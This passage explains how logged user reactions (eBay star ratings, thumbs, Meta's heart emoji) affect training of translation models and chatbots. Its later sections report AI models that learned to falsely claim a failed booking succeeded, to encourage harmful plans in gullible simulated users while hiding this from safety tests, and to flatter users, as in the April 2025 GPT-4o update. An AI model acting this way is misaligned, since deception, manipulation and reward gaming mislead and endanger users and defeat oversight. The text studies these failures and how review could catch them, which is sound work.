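| Automatic tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored batches for later audits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
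| People judge the candidate's answers first | Yes | Yes | A small sample at most |
| A month of expert testing first | Yes | No | No |
| Harm that takes three weeks to appear is visible before the next release | Yes | No | No |

An operator could train a new candidate every week and still give each one a month of expert testing by testing several at once and releasing each a month after it was trained. But later candidates would build on earlier ones that had not yet passed, so one failure could force the operator to discard a month of work. Each candidate would also learn from older data, because the reactions would be to a model several versions behind.

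The experiments on refresh intervals measured the interval in updates, not days, so they give little reason to accept these losses for the sake of better training. A few hundred updates can take an afternoon, and the candidate can then wait a month for testing without becoming less stable. A shorter calendar interval does help when users' requests change quickly, as when programmers adopt a new software library.

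## What logged human feedback measures

Every method described so far takes the stored reward as given, whether training happens once or in repeated batches. But suppose shoppers rate a translated product title mostly by how much they like the product. An unbiased estimator would then correctly predict how many stars a new translation model would earn, but the developer would still know little about how well the model translates.

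### Star ratings on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues found a similar case at eBay in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018). Shoppers on the Spanish site saw machine-translated product titles, could hover over a title to read the English original, and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

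Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (Spearman's ρ = −0.05, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation). Shoppers gave one title for bush beans a single star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. The experts hardly agreed with each other either (Fleiss' κ = 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so part of the mismatch comes from noise in their ratings.

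Three other annotators had the easier task of judging whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. They were more consistent with each other (κ = 0.45) and accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones, so subtracting a baseline from such a log would penalise many translations that were fine. The shoppers had no instructions about what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the product, its photo or the whole shopping experience influenced their ratings.

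They then trained a neural translation model whose earlier training data included no product titles. Their version of DPM normalised the weights within each batch and subtracted a running average from the rewards, and the doubly controlled objective (DC) added a reward model. For comparison, they repeated the training with simulated ratings, calculated by comparing the starting model's translations with human ones. The table shows BLEU scores.

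| Training | Shoppers' stars | Simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| DPM | 28.19 | 30.19 |
| DPM with shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 28.20 |
| DC | 28.41 | 31.11 |

With simulated ratings, both methods improved the model, and shuffling the ratings removed the gain. With the shoppers' stars, shuffling made no difference. So the methods could learn from good ratings, but they learned nothing useful about translation from the stars. DC still raised the score predicted by its own reward model, because that model greatly overestimated the quality of translations with serious faults.

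### Copying the log, and learning from searches

Supervised training on the logged translations worked much better. Kreutzer and colleagues combined it with a reward for new samples that resembled the logged translations. They also used a second log, in which eBay stored shoppers' Spanish search queries with the translated titles they clicked on. The last row of the table adds a reward for each word in the title that matches the query.

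| Training | BLEU | Query words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 46% |
| Copying all rated titles | 34.47 | 63% |
| Copying only titles with five stars | 34.35 | Not reported |
| Copying a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | Not reported |
| Copying all clicked titles | 34.39 | 63% |
| Clicked titles, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68% |

Choosing the five-star titles was not significantly better than choosing titles at random. The six-point gain came from exposure to the translations of eBay's production system, which handled product titles far better than the starting model. A developer who started from the production system would have gained little from copying its translations.

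The search signal raised BLEU by only 0.13 points over copying the same titles, and mainly changed the choice of words. For example, the model learned to translate "drill" as *taladro*, the word used in the human reference, instead of *perforadora*. The model also made a new mistake, translating make-up foundation as *fundación*, which means a charitable foundation.

A shopper's query is more informative than a star rating because it contains words the shopper would use for the product, which are part of a correct answer. The signal is still partial, and without the supervised training, the model would have learned to write titles containing only query words.

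### Five-point ratings and pairwise judgements

More careful ratings can work even in small numbers. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) gained more than one BLEU point from a reward model trained on five-point ratings of 800 translations. They also compared such ratings with pairwise judgements, measuring consistency with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

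| Measure | Five-point ratings | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, after filtering | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves, after filtering | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Difficulty, as judged by the raters (1 to 10) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite reliability figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairs as evidence against the common belief that pairs are easier to judge. People do find it hard to choose between two translations that differ by only a few words. But the two figures were filtered differently. For the ratings, the researchers removed people who were inconsistent with themselves, and for the pairs, they removed translations on which people disagreed. They also rescaled each person's ratings to correct for harsh and generous raters. Before the filtering and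 rescaling, the two kinds of feedback were equally unreliable between raters, and people repeated their own pairwise choices more consistently than their ratings.

An operator can filter paid raters this way because each one judges many outputs, but most users of a public service react too rarely for the operator to tell whether they are harsh, generous or inconsistent.

Random disagreement damages training less than these low figures suggest, but it can make it hard to measure whether the training worked. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to choose the more engaging of two chatbot responses. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair predicted 71.0% of the choices on which all three agreed. One trained only on unanimous choices did no better, at 70.9%, and an untrained baseline reached 66.8%. When they tested against single labels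 instead, the improvement over the baseline shrank from 4.1 points to 1.2.

### Who reacts

When satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates, the log is biased in a way that doesn't average out over more ratings. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 80% of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the log contains 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the reactions are positive.

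A chatbot that satisfied 44% of its users would produce the same log if satisfied and dissatisfied users both reacted at a rate of 3.6%. Collecting a hundred times as many reactions would not help anyone tell the two chatbots apart.

If q is the share of satisfied users, and r₊ and r₋ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users react, the positive share of the log is

q r₊ / [ q r₊ + (1 − q) r₋ ].

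As long as r₊ and r₋ stay the same, a better model gets a larger positive share, so the developer can at least rank models. But a model can also change these rates. Suppose a second chatbot satisfies only 70% of users, but its warm tone leads 6% of the satisfied ones to press thumbs-up. It gets 420 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down. Its feedback is 58% positive, so it looks better than the first chatbot even though it satisfies fewer users.

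### Why propensities do not correct for silence

Propensities correct for how the service chose its outputs, but not for which users responded. If a service picked its answers at random and recorded every propensity, annoyed users would still be overrepresented among those who reacted. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the old policy's choices and missing labels as separate obstacles to learning from logs.

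To correct for both, each record would need the weight

[ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] × [ 1 / P(reaction | x, y, opinion) ].

In the example, this means counting each thumbs-up 1/0.02 = 50 times and each thumbs-down 1/0.1 = 10 times, which gives the correct totals of 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users. The operator may know μ but not the reaction rates, because satisfied and dissatisfied users who give no rating look the same in the log.

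The problem is easier if the chance of reacting depends only on things the operator records. If people react more often to recipes than to tax advice, for example, the operator can measure both rates and reweight the topics. A survey of randomly chosen users could measure satisfaction directly if most of them replied.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to correct the bias without a survey. They sort conversations into topics and estimate the quality of each. Every topic has three unknowns (q, r₊ and r₋) but only two observed counts, so they assume that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to react, with wide margins on both figures. These assumptions are Bayesian priors, so the data can shift them, but the estimates still depend on them.

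The test of the method used about 10,000 answers with quality scores from GPT-4. By those scores, 62.5% of them were good. The test then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to react when dissatisfied.

| Estimate | Share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's scores | 62.5% | |
| Simple average of the reactions | 26.2% | |
| Reweighting by topic only | 37.9% | |
| Correction with the added assumptions | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

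The correction removed most of the error, and in 50 repeated simulations its interval always contained the right value. But the test conditions were favourable, because the assumed 7% exactly matched the average rate at which satisfied users reacted in the simulation, and 16.7% of the answers received feedback, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan give for real deployments. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to react than satisfied ones, the correction was off by 12.5 points and the simple average by 2.5.

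An operator would have to choose the assumed rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest doubling the observed thumbs-up rate to get r₊, and dividing the number of thumbs-down by the number of thumbs-up to get r₋/r₊. In the earlier example, this gives r₊ = 3.2% and r₋ = 4%. With these rates, the equations give q = 50%, but the true value is 80%. The shortcut always gives 50% because it assumes that half of the users are satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the margins are wide enough to tolerate this error for any quality between 30% and 70%, but many products may fall outside that range. Their method also assumes that all feedback is honest.

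### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Accurate reports of satisfaction in a log can also reward harmful behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with users simulated by language models. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to these users and was then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

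In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted approval for them.

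Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible, so only a minority would reward harmful advice. Each user's description contained hints about whether they were gullible. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The starting model had behaved well in almost all of these situations, but random variation in its answers produced enough harmful ones for it to learn the behaviour within a few rounds of training. A single log from a well-behaved model would contain few harmful answers to reinforce. Training in repeated batches is riskier because each new log comes from a model that has already shifted towards harmful behaviour.

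Two common remedies had limited success. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

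The researchers designed the users' weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. Over the next two years, OpenAI and Meta published accounts of training on real users' reactions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

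OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. This explanation is more cautious than the common summary that thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

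OpenAI released the update after offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the offline evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they were likely to share the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release.

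### Training for hearts at Meta

Meta trained a chatbot on a different reaction, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues chose the heart partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart.

They trained a reward model on a million logged messages to predict hearts. They then used it, together with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter model on fresh samples. They tested three versions live, each on at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

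| Measure | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with the first version | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training increased hearts by 28%, but hearts were so rare that this amounts to about 280 more per million messages. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

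People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, when the chatbot is also saying goodbye. In the log, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The reward model therefore learned to give goodbyes high scores, whether or not the goodbyes themselves had pleased anyone. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

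Han and colleagues tested the reward model on ten earlier chatbots that had not been trained to earn hearts. Its average score for each chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often that chatbot received hearts. They suggest using the reward model to screen new models, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those other checks are essential because a model that gets hearts by flattering users would still score well on the reward model.

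### Why another team at Meta kept reactions out of direct training

The CharacterFlywheel project, which builds AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, made a different choice. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or press thumbs-up, but decided that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

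- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer. The reward model then prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation.
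- The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier, and too little to the latest response.

A propensity would not correct any of these errors. In the first, the clarifying question may have made the final answer good, but only the final answer gets the credit.

Nie and colleagues instead used trained annotators' choices as the main reward, and used the predicted reactions only to help rank candidate responses for supervised training. An earlier failure had also made them cautious. Their reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, engagement per active user was 2.9% lower. They now try to keep the reward model's win rates below 65%.

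The decision to avoid direct training rests on these observations alone, because Nie and colleagues report no live comparison between a model trained on reactions and one trained without them. User behaviour also still determines the project's direction, because each new version had a week-long live test of engagement, the stated goal. Choosing among versions this way is a slower form of optimisation, and it can still favour a chatbot that people use more than is good for them.

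### What review before release could catch

Some of these faults are easy to find in a candidate's answers. A script that searched 1,000 messages from each version of Meta's chatbot would find "bye" in about 7 from the original and about 28 from the version trained most strongly to get hearts. The drop in follow-up questions would be just as easy to see. A reviewer can also easily catch false claims about bookings by comparing the chatbot's messages with its tool records, which the user never sees.

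Flattery is harder to detect because each flattering answer can look reasonable by itself. A tester can pose as two people with opposite opinions, ask the same question as each, and check whether the model agrees with both. OpenAI could have run such a test before releasing its update. Some of its testers noticed a problem without one, which suggests that offline review could have caught the flattery if the company had given their impressions more weight.

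Random sampling is a poor way to find manipulation of a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from that group, and may dismiss the one or two that appear as isolated mistakes. Average ratings could even improve, because the manipulated users are pleased. Testers need to write prompts in the voice of people who are dependent, gullible or in crisis, and compare the answers with those other users get. This works only for vulnerabilities the testers think of.

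Offline review cannot measure effects that appear after the conversation ends. An expert can recognise dangerous medical advice from the text, but cannot tell from a log whether months of reassuring conversations have helped someone or made them more isolated. In either case, the user may send hearts and return the following week. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to follow up with users over time, including those who never reacted and those who stopped using the service.
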